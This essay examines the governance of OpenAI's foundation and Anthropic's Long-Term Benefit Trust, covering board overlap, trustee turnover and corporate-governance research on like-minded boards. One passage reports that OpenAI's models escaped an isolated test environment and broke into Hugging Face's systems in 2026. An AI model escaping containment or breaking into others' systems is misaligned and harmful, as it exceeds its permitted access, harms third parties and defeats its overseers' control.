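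The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or stop releasing a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds for release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and must receive the same information as the directors. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

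Other conditions are weaker than they look. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides whether a director's outside relationships compromise that independence. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each board, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

The memorandum also requires a nominating committee of independent directors, but only at the company. It sets no rule for how the foundation finds its own directors, who choose all the other directors. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California. Critics say it's full of holes* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked what safeguards would preserve the foundation's independence.

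Clause 14 of the memorandum deals most directly with board overlap. It required "at least one current [nonprofit] director", in addition to the safety committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring.

The word "current" is ambiguous. It could mean someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum, in which case one of the overlapping directors had to give up a seat on the company's board. It could also mean anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives. OpenAI's *Our structure* supports the first, stricter reading, because it says that a second foundation director will "transition" to serving exclusively on the foundation's board. Delaware required only that the nonprofit have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department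 of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government on AI standards. According to the foundation's announcement, he is a director of the foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards.

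Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, since he and Kolter are two directors who do not sit on the company's board. Whether it satisfies California's depends on the meaning of "current". The foundation connected his appointment with its commitments to the attorneys general, but did not claim that it met California's condition. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any of the 2025 directors has left the company's board.

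Under either reading, or a combination of the two, a large majority of the foundation's directors sit on both boards. With Christiano, nine of the eleven do (82%). If OpenAI had instead moved one of its ten existing directors to the foundation alone, eight of ten would (80%). If it had done both, eight of eleven would (73%).

The identity of the extra director matters more. An existing director who gave up a company seat would keep the same opinions, whereas Christiano brings different ones. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, while warning that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think that the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to make this risk acceptable. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's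 safety practices in particular.

A board that wanted only loyal directors would probably not have picked the safety researcher OpenAI added. He was one of four safety researchers the old board considered in 2023, none of whom it appointed. He also has old ties to Open Philanthropy, which anyone still counting directors' ties to effective altruism would have to include. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) shows how differently the press saw him from the bankers who had joined in July.

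A less flattering possibility is that OpenAI appointed a well-known critic to reassure the public after disclosing a serious security incident that summer, while giving him only one of eleven board votes. He will have more influence on the safety committee. If its other members have not changed since 2024, he is one of five there, and he and Kolter need only one of the other three (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) to form a majority.

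### Who proposed the directors

The evidence about nominations is good for November 2023 but poor for later appointments. Altman proposed Taylor and Summers, although somebody else may have thought of Summers first. Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann. Nobody has disclosed who proposed the other eight new directors, whom else the board considered, or whether any director blocked a candidate. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 and has been able to vote on all later appointments, but that does not mean he selected the candidates.

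OpenAI has neither published nor changed its process for choosing directors, so outsiders have to guess from the directors' careers whether Altman selected them. Publishing the process would be the easiest way to answer the accusation that he did, if it is false. If it is true, the board would still have good reason to publish the process or change it.

Those careers are stronger evidence of a shared outlook than of a faction. People who have run large companies tend to value growth, stability and experienced management, and they may agree on these without consulting one another. Most of them have no known personal tie to Altman. The exceptions are Taylor, if McCauley's recollection is right, and Simo, who went to work for him. Vélez and Vince both worked at Goldman Sachs, but Vélez left for other firms years ago.

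### What the board has done with its power

The most worrying decision since 2023 was the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, under which the nonprofit would have kept shares in the for-profit company but stopped controlling it. The directors of a charity were proposing to give up its main power over AI, which would have pleased investors and freed management from supervision.

The directors changed course in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to California's attorney general that the nonprofit's board had decided to remain in control after "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders, and discussions with both attorneys general. The two officials could have challenged the restructuring in court, so it is hard to know whether the directors were persuaded or gave in to pressure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the final arrangement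 a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission.

A captured board might have proposed the original plan, but so might sincere directors who believed that OpenAI could not raise enough money under the old structure and that a charity with valuable shares could do more good than one with control of a failing company. Private messages or minutes might show which explanation is right. Without them, the plan is the best evidence of capture since 2023, but it is not conclusive.

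Outsiders can learn less about the board's independence from two other decisions. The board rejected Musk's offer to buy OpenAI because, according to Taylor's testimony, the directors did not think one person should control the mission. That was a sensible reason, but Altman also opposed the sale, so a board loyal to him and an independent one would both have refused. The directors also approved the final restructuring unanimously, but the attorneys general had spent nearly a year negotiating its terms, so most of the arguments may have taken place before the vote.

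The board handled safety oversight badly at first. When it created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it named Altman as one of the committee's four leaders, so he would help assess his own company's precautions (OpenAI, 2024). Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that in September 2024 the board reorganised the committee as an independent body with the power to delay releases. Altman and Taylor left the committee, and Kolter became its chair.

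The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested the delay of a model twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said that nobody had pushed back. These are the only clear refusals on record. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony from the trial transcript, although it weakens the campaign's case. Kolter did not say which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so they may have had little effect on OpenAI. But a board entirely under management's control would not have given the committee this power and then let it delay releases.

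The committee's role in the events of summer 2026 is much less clear. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the break-in. If nobody did, the directors were as poorly informed as their predecessors, but if the committee knew and let the tests continue, it was itself at fault. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

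The foundation has also had few people to help it check on the company. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Not For Private Gain found that its later hires worked on grants and general operations, and found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. When a lawyer asked Taylor about safety research staff, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may have meant only that the company employs the researchers, but the description is odd because the foundation has a committee that can halt the company's releases.

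No director has publicly voted against Altman on a major question since 2023. This is weak evidence that the directors obey him, because boards rarely publish their disagreements, and Kolter's testimony revealed delays that outsiders had not known about. The directors may also defer to Altman without being his allies, since their predecessors nearly lost the company by dismissing him and any later board would have to consider that risk. Dismissing him would also take six votes on a board of eleven, instead of the four needed in 2023.

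## Anthropic's trust and its change of membership

The people who founded Anthropic in 2021 came from OpenAI, but they gave their company a different kind of overseer from OpenAI's, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust's main power is to elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors, and no executive sits on it. In September 2023 its five trustees came largely from effective altruist and AI safety organisations. By October 2026 four of those five had left, and the trustees included a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist.

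### How trustees and directors get their seats

When Anthropic introduced the trust, it wrote that its board had chosen the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees would serve one-year terms, and future trustees would be "elected by a vote of the Trustees". A trustee who wants to stay presumably needs the other trustees' support every year, and they can quietly drop someone by letting that person's term run out.

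According to later announcements, the company has a part in the choice. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". This could mean that the trustees ask whether the company knows of any problem with their candidate, or that the founders suggest names and the trustees approve them.

According to Anthropic, the trustees are paid only for their time. The prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice.

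The trust's share of the board grew in stages. The original plan was for the trust to elect one director, then two, then three out of five, as its designers described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now elects four of seven. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the shares began trading, kept this majority unchanged from the October prospectus. It also kept the founders' 50.1% of general votes, which a single special share carries.

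The trustees and the founders therefore choose the whole board, so the people who bought shares in November 2026 elect no directors. Popular AI reports that if a majority of the founders cannot agree, the votes on their special share generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The founders also lose their extra votes once fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026).

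In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

Four seats out of seven is a thin majority. If the founders' three directors vote together, they need only one of the trust's four to win. Suppose each of the four has a one in ten chance of siding with the founders, independently of the others. The founders then win with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. If the chance is one in four, they win about 68% of the time. The trustees can remove a director who disappoints them, but that may come too late to change the decision.

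It is less clear whether the trust can stop a decision directly. Four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under then undisclosed terms. Anthropic's account from 2023 describes only a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous study of the company's certificate of incorporation, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives trustees time to act through the directors they elected.

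### Nine trustees in three years

| Joined | Trustee | Main affiliation on joining | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| September 2023 | Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | April 2024, for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
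| September 2023 | Zachary Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US | January 2026 |
| September 2023 | Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity | By October 2026 |
| September 2023 | Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Still chair |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | – |
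| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former California Supreme Court justice | August 2026, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | Economist; former chair of the Federal Reserve | – |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard University | – |

The trust's membership has changed quickly for a body that chooses its own members. Four people have joined in just over three years, so new members have filled about a quarter of its seats each year, roughly three times the rate at which large American companies replace directors. The trust has also had vacancies for long periods, with only three of its five seats filled from April 2024 to June 2025.

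The number of people who elect a trustee can therefore be very small. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Stubbs took one of two open seats, so only three trustees were in office to elect him. If a simple majority is enough, two people could have filled the seat. The trust elects most of the board of a company that was valued at about $1.5 trillion, according to press reports, when it sold shares the next month.

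### The first trustees and effective altruism

Loeber counted the ties of OpenAI's directors. Anyone who did the same for Anthropic's first trustees would have found a far denser set of connections.

Robinson ran the American counterpart of the charity whose board McCauley sat on, and in 2024 he became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, and Bahl's charity had long received money on GiveWell's recommendation. Matheny had founded Toner's research centre at Georgetown, and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy.

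Some of these connections involved Anthropic's founders. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company's staff in 2025. Christiano had once been a housemate of her brother Dario, the chief executive. Some of the effective altruists connected to Anthropic in 2023 were friends of its founders, so a trustee from the movement could also have been too close to the people the trust was supposed to check.

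This is a serious objection to how Anthropic's board filled the first seats, but it is weaker as a claim about what the trustees believed. Bahl and Shah ran organisations that fight disease in poor countries, and neither job implies any particular view of AI. Anthropic said it had looked for people of strong character who understood the risks and benefits of AI and where the technology was heading. Such a search would have turned up many people in or near the movement, as with the safety researchers OpenAI's board considered in 2023.

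The trustees' behaviour is better evidence. For fourteen months, Robinson, Shah and Bahl were the only trustees. They had two empty seats and could have filled both with people from the same circles, since no one could outvote them. They chose Fontaine, who had advised the Republican senator John McCain on foreign policy and runs a defence think tank. A like-minded majority that always picks its own kind, as in the nine-seat illustration, would not have chosen him.

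Fontaine had some connection to the network through his think tank, which had received Open Philanthropy grants for work on AI. But Open Philanthropy funded many research institutes, and nothing in his career suggests that he was an effective altruist.

### The directors the trust elected

| Elected | Director | Background | Trustees in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps (resigned May 2026) | Co-founder and chief executive of the data software company Confluent | Shah, Bahl, Robinson |
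| May 2025 | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Shah, Bahl, Robinson |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft; official in the first Trump White House | Included Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan | Physician; chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Included Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar |

When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say that the trust had elected him. Loops inferred this by working out who had filled the other seats.

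Neither of the two directors whom the effective altruist trustees elected came from their movement or from AI safety research. Christiano had left the trust a month before Kreps's appointment and may have helped with the search, but he had been gone for a year when the trust chose Hastings. When Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment, it also said that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. The board thus gained a software executive and lost a director from the movement's largest funder while people with ties to the movement controlled the trust.

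Some observers were more worried that the trust would do too little. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the trust's unpublished terms might give it no real power. The essay welcomed Kreps's appointment but questioned whether it had happened on schedule.

The trust's later record gives that worry some support. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust first had all four of its directors when Narasimhan was elected on 14 April 2026. Its majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October.

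During the vacancy, the trust had elected three of the board's six directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the rules in force before the share sale, according to loops, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would therefore have won a vote that split along those lines. Trustees would have had good reason to fill the vacant seat whether they wanted to take over the company or only to check its management.

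### A wider range of views

Anthropic explains the new trustees by saying that AI affects many parts of society and the trust needs people who understand them. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees are chosen for expertise "across a wide range of areas". Daniela Amodei expected his judgment to help the company anticipate how AI will affect workers and economies. In announcing Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic praised his knowledge of law, governance and international affairs at a time when governments were adopting AI quickly.

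The company's reasons for choosing Stubbs had more to do with his temperament. According to Kahn, Amodei said Stubbs had a record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which few physicists had expected. Shah pointed to Stubbs's experience of running large scientific collaborations. Stubbs has also written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI when models give different answers to the same question.

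This accurately describes the trustees' professions. In 2023 three of the five ran charities, and two of those worked on global health. The four trustees of October 2026 have spent their careers in global health, foreign policy, economics and physics. The later group would probably notice effects of AI that the first would have missed, such as a model's use in a military crisis or a sudden loss of jobs.

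It is harder to establish that the new trustees brought a wider range of outlooks. An economist and a physicist may have different training and still agree on whether Anthropic should delay a model. The appointment announcements praise the trustees' judgment but do not say how dangerous the trustees think AI is, or what would persuade them to oppose the founders.

### One network in place of another

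The same careers also support a less flattering interpretation, that the trust moved from one social circle to another. Its newer members have held senior positions at the Federal Reserve, Harvard, the California Supreme Court and think tanks that advise the US government. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence and technology. The four directors the trust has elected have similar backgrounds, and include two chief executives of large companies and a former White House official.

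People with such careers are used to working with governments and large institutions. They may trust official assurances more readily than a young AI researcher would, and they may hesitate to take a step that investors and officials would think reckless. But the trust might one day need to take such a step to fulfil its purpose. In 2023 Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to the potential for "extreme events", in which the interests of humanity and shareholders might conflict.

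The new trustees' standing could also help Anthropic sell shares to the public, which it was preparing to do in 2026. A trust with Bernanke on it looks more reassuring to an investor than one with the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The trust elected Bernanke and Stubbs after Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June, which fits this explanation. The timing also fits the company's explanation, because Anthropic's effects on the economy were growing too.

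The weakness of this account is that "established institutions" is a very large network. The Federal Reserve has little to do with observational cosmology, and nobody has shown that the newer trustees were friends, paid each other or had worked together. The founding group had closer connections. If the later trustees share anything, it is a kind of seniority, which alone does not make them a faction or reliable allies of management.

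### Lost expertise in AI safety

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His complaint is narrower than the charge that the trust has been captured. Sensible, independent trustees could still fail if they did not understand the technical evidence that a model was dangerous.

Anthropic's description of the trust supports his argument. In 2023 it listed four kinds of expertise the trustees were supposed to have: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The November 2026 amendment to the prospectus has the same list. Fontaine clearly covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise. None of the trustees has made a career in AI safety. Stubbs understands scientific evidence and uses AI tools daily, but that is different from knowing how a model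 might deceive the people who test it.

Christiano was the only technical AI safety researcher among the founding trustees, and Matheny had the most experience of AI policy. Both had left by April 2024, within seven months, for reasons unrelated to any known dispute. Neither the three remaining trustees nor the larger group that followed replaced either of them with a safety researcher. This expertise was therefore already gone when Bernanke and Stubbs were appointed, though either seat could have gone to someone who restored it.

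The directors do not make up for the trust's lack of AI safety expertise. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has useful experience from his years at a company that must prove its drugs are safe before selling them. But the director who knows most about AI safety is Dario Amodei, the executive the board oversees. OpenAI's foundation has two AI safety researchers among its directors, including Christiano.

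A trust can take expert advice without having an expert as a member, and Anthropic employs many safety researchers who could brief it. But those researchers work for the company, so trustees who rely on them cannot easily tell when the company's view of a risk is mistaken. One more seat was open after Stubbs joined, and filling it with a safety researcher who has no ties to Anthropic would address much of Mowshowitz's criticism.

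### Nominations, ties and conduct

The evidence about nominations is clearest for the first trustees, because Anthropic's board chose them. Outsiders don't know who proposed the four later trustees, who else was considered, or whether the company objected to anyone. Loops also pointed out that the trust appeared to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict its choice of directors. If so, the trustees would have less freedom in filling the four board seats than their power to elect suggests.

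Management may have another way to influence who fills those seats. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors to handle nominations, but KSL reports that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" and exempts it from such rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders the trust was meant to limit, on its nominating committee. She has no vote in the trust, but if the committee suggests candidates to the trustees, she could affect the choice of directors who are supposed to be independent of her.

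Of the ties, Cuéllar's is the most troubling. He was a trustee for about seven months and then took a senior job at the company. As with Simo's move from OpenAI's board to its management, the hope of a job could have made him reluctant to oppose the founders. He gave up his seat when he took the job, but the date when he and Anthropic began to discuss it is not public. If the talks began only after the trust elected Narasimhan in April, they could not have affected that vote. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by publishing the date, and a rule that trustees must wait a few years before working for the company would prevent the problem from recurring.

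Evidence of how the trustees act is the scarcest. Anthropic announces whom the trust elects, but not how each trustee voted or which candidates they passed over, so outsiders cannot tell a unanimous election from a bitter three-to-two vote. The trust was two months old when Anthropic's leaders and OpenAI's directors discussed a merger on a call in 2023. In his account of the call, Sutskever did not say whether anyone had told the trustees.

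The elections of Kreps, Hastings and Fontaine count against the claim that effective altruists used the trust to install their own people. They don't show that the trustees were independent of the founders, who might have been equally happy with all three. The most useful evidence of independence would be a case in which the trustees elected someone other than the founders' choice or removed a director the founders wanted to keep, but no such case has become public.

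## Whether a shared outlook is a fault in a board with a mission

Directors who are supposed to protect a mission have to believe in it strongly enough to give up money for it, so some agreement among them is necessary. Critics of OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards nonetheless usually assume that like-minded directors are a problem.

### The case for agreement

AI companies are under constant pressure to release products sooner, because investors want returns, employees own shares, and customers can go to a rival. Directors committed to the mission can resist this pressure for longer. A director who only half believes in it will find a respectable reason for each concession, and no single one will look like a betrayal.

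Directors who reject the purpose would also dilute it, however honest they were. A temperance charity that gave half its board seats to brewers would soon stop being a temperance charity. Similarly, directors who think AI catastrophe is a fantasy would sincerely vote against every costly precaution. People who worry about dilution have in mind decisions like OpenAI's abandoned plan to end the nonprofit's control.

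Agreement also saves time. If a model starts behaving dangerously, directors who trust one another can go straight to deciding what to do, while a board that spends days debating whether AI can be dangerous at all will probably act too late.

### What a chief executive tells a friendly board

Economists have worked out one argument for trust in detail. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) starts from the fact that directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. They depend on him for information in both roles. If he tells them what he knows, they give better advice but can also overrule him more easily.

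In the model, a company has to choose one project from a very large number. The chief executive often knows which group of projects is worth investigating, but the board does not. The directors have the expertise to find the best project in that group, but only if he tells them where to look. He prefers a slightly different project from the one shareholders would choose, and he enjoys being in charge for its own sake.

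The chief executive first decides whether to share his information with the directors. They then decide how hard to monitor him, and the harder they try, the more likely they are to take over the choice of project. If they don't, he chooses the project after hearing their advice.

Let *I* be the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and *b* the value he places on staying in control. Let *V* be his uncertainty about the best project if the board advises him without his information, and *v* the smaller uncertainty that remains if it advises him with it. Sharing the information raises the chance that the board takes over by *I* × *v*. He therefore shares it if

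*V* − *v* ≥ *I* × *v* × (*b* − *v*)

The left side is his gain from better advice. The right side is his expected loss of control, minus a small amount because he would rather be overruled by a well-informed board than a poorly informed one.

When *b* is greater than *v*, the condition sets a limit on independence:

*I* ≤ (*V* − *v*) / (*v* × (*b* − *v*))

He tells the board everything up to this limit and nothing beyond it. If he cares a great deal about control, doubling *b* roughly halves the independence he will tolerate.

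Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendly board that knows what is happening than with a stricter one that doesn't. But friendly directors also monitor less. If the chief executive values control so much that he would confide only in a very weak board, shareholders may prefer a fully independent one, even though it will be badly informed.

Adams and Ferreira also considered having one board advise the chief executive and another supervise him, with the advisers not passing on what they hear. The chief executive then confides fully in the advisers, but the supervisors often lack information. Shareholders prefer a single board when the chief executive cares little about control and two boards when he cares a lot. OpenAI's defence of its overlapping directors resembles the argument for a single board, while Anthropic's trust is closer to a separate supervisor.

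The model is about directors who are friendly to the chief executive, but directors who agree with one another may not be. Toner and McCauley shared many concerns about AI, but by late 2023 Altman could hardly have considered them friendly. His alleged failure to tell the board about ChatGPT's release would fit the model if he expected interference, but a simple lack of candour would explain it equally well. A friendlier board might have heard about the release in time to act and still done nothing.

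### Whether friendly boards hear more bad news

The closest test of this idea is *Similarity Breeds Trust* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which uses political donations to measure how close each chief executive's politics were to those of the company's independent directors. The sample covers 26,228 company-years in the United States between 2000 and 2019.

Outsiders can't observe what a chief executive tells the board, so the researchers looked for its effects. When the chief executive and directors were closer politically, the company's share price was less likely to crash suddenly, and the company was more likely to sell acquisitions that had gone badly and write down assets that were losing money. Independent directors also made larger profits when they traded the company's shares, which suggests they knew more about the company.

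Well-governed companies might both avoid crashes and choose particular kinds of directors, so these patterns alone don't show that similar politics had any effect. To address this, Dasgupta and colleagues used the expansion of Sinclair, a conservative owner of local television stations. When Sinclair bought a station, directors living nearby moved towards the Republican Party, while chief executives did not noticeably change. Some boards therefore moved politically closer to their chief executive, and others further away, for reasons that had little to do with the company. The link with crashes remained in this analysis. The method assumes that the new station affected crashes only through directors' politics, which might be wrong if it also changed how local news covered the company.

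The benefit appeared only where shareholders were in a strong position, because large institutions held many of the shares or management had few legal defences against them. Where shareholders were weak, similar politics did not reduce crashes, chief executives who performed badly were less likely to lose their jobs, and the company was worth less. *External Networking*, a study of connections between chief executives and directors, found a similar pattern. Merger bids by companies with many such connections cost their shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids, and the damage occurred mainly where shareholder rights were weak.

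These findings are discouraging for the OpenAI Foundation because no shareholder can remove its directors. A chief executive discloses a problem early if he fears losing his job when it comes out later. If he expects his board to protect him whatever happens, he may as well keep quiet. State attorneys general put some pressure on the foundation, but they are a much less immediate threat than an angry majority of shareholders.

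### Directors who joined after the chief executive

The best-known evidence against friendly boards concerns co-opted directors. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) studied about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, 47% of a board's members were co-opted.

Boards are more likely to force out a chief executive after a year of poor share returns. Coles and colleagues found that this link was almost two thirds weaker when the share of co-opted directors, those appointed after the chief executive took office, was one standard deviation higher (about 79% rather than 47%). The chief executive's pay was also roughly 7% higher. Co-opted directors who counted as independent were no better at monitoring than other co-opted directors. Independent directors appointed before the chief executive were associated with closer monitoring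 and lower pay.

The researchers controlled for how long the chief executive had been in office, since anyone who stays for a decade will see most of the board change. They also used a 2002 rule change, when the main American stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. This forced some companies to appoint new independent directors under a sitting chief executive, so co-option rose at these companies whether or not the chief executive was powerful. The effect on pay remained clear, and the effect on dismissals was in the same direction but with weaker statistical evidence.

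Coles and colleagues also had to guess which departures were forced, and they counted every chief executive who left before 60 as forced out. Some of those people must have left for better jobs.

In September 2026, nine directors on the OpenAI Foundation's board were co-opted, meaning they had joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019. They made up 82% of the board, about one standard deviation above the average in the study. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, only one of its six members was co-opted. This contrast fits the research, but the one co-opted member, Toner, voted to dismiss him, so the date a director joined is only a rough guide to loyalty.

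Share returns are also a poor test of a board with a mission. If a safety delay costs the company a lot of money and the directors keep the chief executive who ordered it, they have done their duty. A more useful test would be whether co-opted directors are slower to dismiss someone who misleads them about safety, but Coles and colleagues did not study that.

Job security may also have benefits. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted directors to more innovation, apparently because managers who don't fear dismissal are more willing to try things that may fail. At an AI company, the same security could help a chief executive hold back a profitable model or risk releasing a dangerous one.

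### Shared mistakes and lost legitimacy

Like-minded directors can go wrong even when none of them is loyal to the chief executive. Suppose nine directors each have a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a model is safe. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If they all read the same briefing and reason about it the same way, they will be right or wrong together, and their vote will be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single director's.

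This argument supports separate judgment among competent people. If nine directors judge independently but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, less often than any one of them. Adding a celebrity who knows nothing about AI would give the board a new opinion but wouldn't improve its judgment.

Directors who think alike are also less likely to ask awkward questions. An executive's explanation sounds complete to them when it is the one they would have given. A director with different assumptions may ask for the test result that the executive left out.

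A shared outlook can also weaken a board's legitimacy. A board needs staff, investors and the public to accept some decisions they dislike, and they will find this harder if all the directors seem to come from one circle. The staff revolt of November 2023 showed that a board's legal powers are of little use when employees refuse to accept a decision. It is unclear how many of those employees minded the directors' beliefs, since many wanted Altman back and had shares to protect. A narrow membership is also embarrassing in itself for a board that claims to act for humanity.

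### Varied politics and opposed camps

If shared mistakes are a serious problem, boards with more varied opinions should perform better. *Corporate boards' political ideology diversity and firm performance* (Kim, Pantzalis and Park, 2013) found that companies with more politically diverse boards performed better and had fewer problems with self-serving managers. It used personal donations to measure the political distance between the chief executive, the inside directors and the outside directors. The paper concluded that outside directors monitor more effectively when their views differ from management's.

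*CEO-board political alignment and firm performance* (Grabowski, Robichaud and Wangrow, 2025) likewise associates political agreement between the chief executive and the board with declines in firm performance, although some psychological traits in the chief executive reduce these declines.

Neither result proves that varied opinions cause success. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warned in their survey of research on boards that who sits on a board is hard to separate from what the board does. A thriving company may easily attract all sorts of directors, while a chief executive powerful enough to put his friends on the board may be harming the company in other ways.

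Directors with varied opinions can also split into opposing camps. *Polarized corporate boards* (Hoang, Ngo and Zhang, 2025) measured how widely directors' politics were spread. According to an earlier version in *Three Essays in Corporate Finance* (Hoang, 2023), the team scored each person by the voting records of the members of Congress he or she had donated to. A director who gave only to moderates of either party would score near the middle.

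Hoang described two ways a divided board might go wrong. Directors who distrust each other might stop sharing what they know and judge the chief executive by the share price alone, so poor returns would lead to dismissal more often. Or they might be unable to agree on anything, so poor returns would lead to dismissal less often. The evidence supported the second possibility. Divided boards were less likely to force out a chief executive after poor returns, especially in presidential election years, and their companies' investment responded about 7% less to changes in opportunities.

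Two further tests supported a causal link. One predicted a board's divisions from those of other local companies, which draw on the same pool of directors. The other used the reshuffling of boards after the rule changes of 2002, which made some boards more divided and others less. The main weakness is in the data on politics, because Hoang could match only 11% of directors and 18% of chief executives to political donations, and donors probably care more about politics than their colleagues do.

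Hoang and colleagues also found that directors whose politics were far from the rest of the board were more likely to leave, so divided boards tended to grow more uniform. The same happened among executives at large American companies from 2008 to 2020, according to *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*. Share prices fell when executives who disagreed politically with most of their team announced their departure, apparently because investors thought the company was losing something valuable.

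The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between groups, such as outside directors and management, while Hoang and colleagues measured the spread across the whole board. Directors can all be distant from the chief executive and still agree with each other, which makes it easier to stand up to him. If they are distant from each other, they may never form a majority against him, so a chief executive who should go can keep his job because the directors are divided as well as because they are loyal to him.

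Whether a shared outlook helps a board also depends on the task. *Board political ideology polarization* reports that politically divided boards were better at processing information and responding to social activists. Knyazeva, Knyazeva and Raheja (2009), in *Do Opposites Attract*, drew on earlier research to suggest that groups gain most from variety when gathering information and lose most when coordinating. A divided board might therefore be good at finding out what could go wrong with a new model but struggle to decide whether to release it.

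### Different faces and different opinions

Companies usually report diversity by sex, race, age or profession because these are easy to count, but these traits are a poor guide to whether directors will disagree. When Dasgupta and colleagues compared political similarity with similarity in sex, age, race, work experience and location, only political similarity had a significant effect on the risk of a share price crash.

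Demographic change can even make a board's opinions more uniform. *A Diverse View on Board Diversity*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that boards with a Republican majority tended to appoint minority directors with opposing politics, while boards with a Democratic majority appointed ones who agreed with them. Both kinds of board would report the same progress on diversity in their annual statistics.

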